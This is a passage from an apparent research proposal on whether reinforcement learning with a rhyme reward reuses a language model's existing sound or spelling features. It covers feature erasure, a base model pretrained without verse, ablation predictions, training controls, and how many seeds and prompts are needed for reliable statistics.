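The result to look for is therefore slower learning, not complete failure. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) found that linear erasure consistently slowed learning in image classifiers. Quadratic erasure, which also removes differences between classes in how pixel values vary together, sometimes backfired. One version transformed each class differently, and some networks eventually learned to recognise the transformation and became more accurate than on unedited images. To avoid this, the rhyme experiment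 should apply the same transformation to every word.

### A base model without verse

To ask the same question about pretraining, the experimenter could pretrain two small models, as Zhao and colleagues did to control their models' pretraining data. One model would learn from an ordinary mixture of text. For the other, the experimenter would replace the poems, song lyrics, nursery rhymes and rhyming dictionaries in that mixture with the same amount of prose.

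This filter removes examples of rhyming but leaves other evidence about sound, such as puns, pronunciation guides and misspellings like "nite". The second model might therefore represent how words sound without ever having used this to predict the end of a line. Reward training could then put that existing feature to a new use, as supervised training seems to have done with the backtracking direction studied by Ward and colleagues.

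The two models would also start with different rhyme rates, which alone would affect learning speed. The experimenter could reduce this difference by fixing most of the second line and having the policy choose the last word from ten options, one of which rhymes. Both models should then start much closer to 10%.

### What each account predicts

In this experiment, an old surface feature would be one that the base model already has for shared letters. A new surface pattern would most likely be a set of memorised word pairs. In the linguistic cases, the model represents sound, either already before training or only afterwards.

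| Case | Learning speed | Transfer to words like "said" | Withheld endings | Ablating the base model's features in the policy | Training after erasing sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, surface | Fast | More look-alikes ("paid") | Improve | Letter features remove the gain | Little change |
| New, surface | Slow, one ending at a time | No change | No change | Little effect on the gain | Little change |
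| Old, linguistic | Fast | More rhymes with other spellings ("red") | Improve | Sound features remove the gain | Slower, or a shift to letters |
| New, linguistic | Slow, perhaps with a late jump | More rhymes with other spellings, but late | Improve late | Little effect on the gain | Little change |

Some results would not show whether the policy reused an existing feature or learned a new one. If the policy answers "said" with "red", it follows sound, but it could have learned that feature before or during reinforcement learning. Similarly, a policy that learns a general rule for matching letters during training would transfer in the same way as one that had the rule from the start. Only learning speed and ablation could separate these possibilities, and learning speed is weak evidence because it depends on how often the base model already earns the reward.

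The accounts are hardest to separate if training builds a new feature out of old ones. A base model might represent the vowel and final consonant of every word, but have nothing that detects whether two words match. A policy that built such a detector would lose its gain if the old sound features were ablated, and would learn more slowly if they were erased before training, as the reuse account predicts. Training only constant vectors added to the frozen base model, as Sinii and colleagues did for mathematics, could help. If the vectors produced the same transfer, a new detector would probably be unnecessary. If they failed, the question would stay open, because the frozen model may need a different kind of change to use features it already has.

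A policy could also learn to require a match in both sound and spelling. Such a policy would not answer "said" with "red" or "paid" more often than before, and neither would a policy that had memorised pairs. The withheld endings separate the two, because the rule that requires both matches still works for "lunch" and "punch".

### Controls for the training

The first control would train a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the rewarded couplets from one of the policy's runs, in the order the policy wrote them. If this supervised copy transfers equally well to "said" and "great", the couplets are enough to produce the result, and the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

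Rewarding couplets at random, at the same rate as the real policy earned its reward at each step, would test whether rhyming increases without any information about rhyme. It might, because Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can amplify a model's most common habits. If the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet, the base model's most probable answer may well rhyme, so making its output less varied could raise the rhyme rate. Having the base model always choose its most probable token would show how much of the gain comes from less varied output.

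The last control rewards an arbitrary letter pattern, such as two final words with the same second letter ("paper" and "wagon"). Training on ordinary text is unlikely to teach a model to match words this way. The experimenter should choose a pattern that the base model produces about as often as it earns the rhyme reward. If the policy learns the arbitrary pattern as quickly as rhyme, fast learning isn't evidence that a rhyme feature already existed. If it learns rhyme much faster, the base model's initial success rate can't explain the difference.

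### Prompts, word families and seeds

Suppose that one policy rhymes on 70% of 200 test prompts and another on 50% of a different 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. The gap of 20 points is more than four times as large, so these two policies almost certainly differ. But this calculation treats every prompt as independent. If the 200 prompts come from 20 rhyme families, ten from each, success on one "-ough" word partly predicts success on the next. With a correlation of 0.2 within families, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7, to 8 points.

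In the patching experiment on Gemma 3 27B, for example, Ma and Rui drew 20 samples for each of five pairs of prompts and treated the pair as the unit of analysis. The success rate was 63%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Treating all 100 samples as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 53% to 72%.

A claim about the effect of training needs several training runs, however many prompts each policy answers, because runs with the same reward can end differently. If policies rhyme at a rate p on average, their true rates vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the experimenter tests each of K policies on n independent prompts, the standard error of their average is roughly

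√[σ²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn)]

With σ = 0.15, p = 0.7, five seeds and 200 prompts, this gives 6.9 points. Using 2,000 prompts lowers it only to 6.7, whereas doubling the number of seeds lowers it to 4.9.

With five seeds per condition, the same variation between seeds gives the difference between two conditions a standard error of at least 9.5 points. A 20-point gap is then 2.1 standard errors, below the 2.3 needed for significance at the 5% level in a t-test. With ten seeds per condition, the gap is about three standard errors, which is enough. Six conditions on Gemma (the rhyme reward, the three training controls and the two kinds of erasure) would therefore take 60 training runs.

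In the comparison between base models with and without verse, the sample size is the number of pretrained models. Ten reward runs from one model without verse would show how that model responds, but its differences from the ordinary model could come from chance in pretraining, so a claim about the pretraining text needs several pretrained models of each kind. With three of each, chance alone would produce complete separation, with every model of one kind scoring higher than every model of the other, in either direction, 10% of the time. With four of each, the probability falls to 2.9%.
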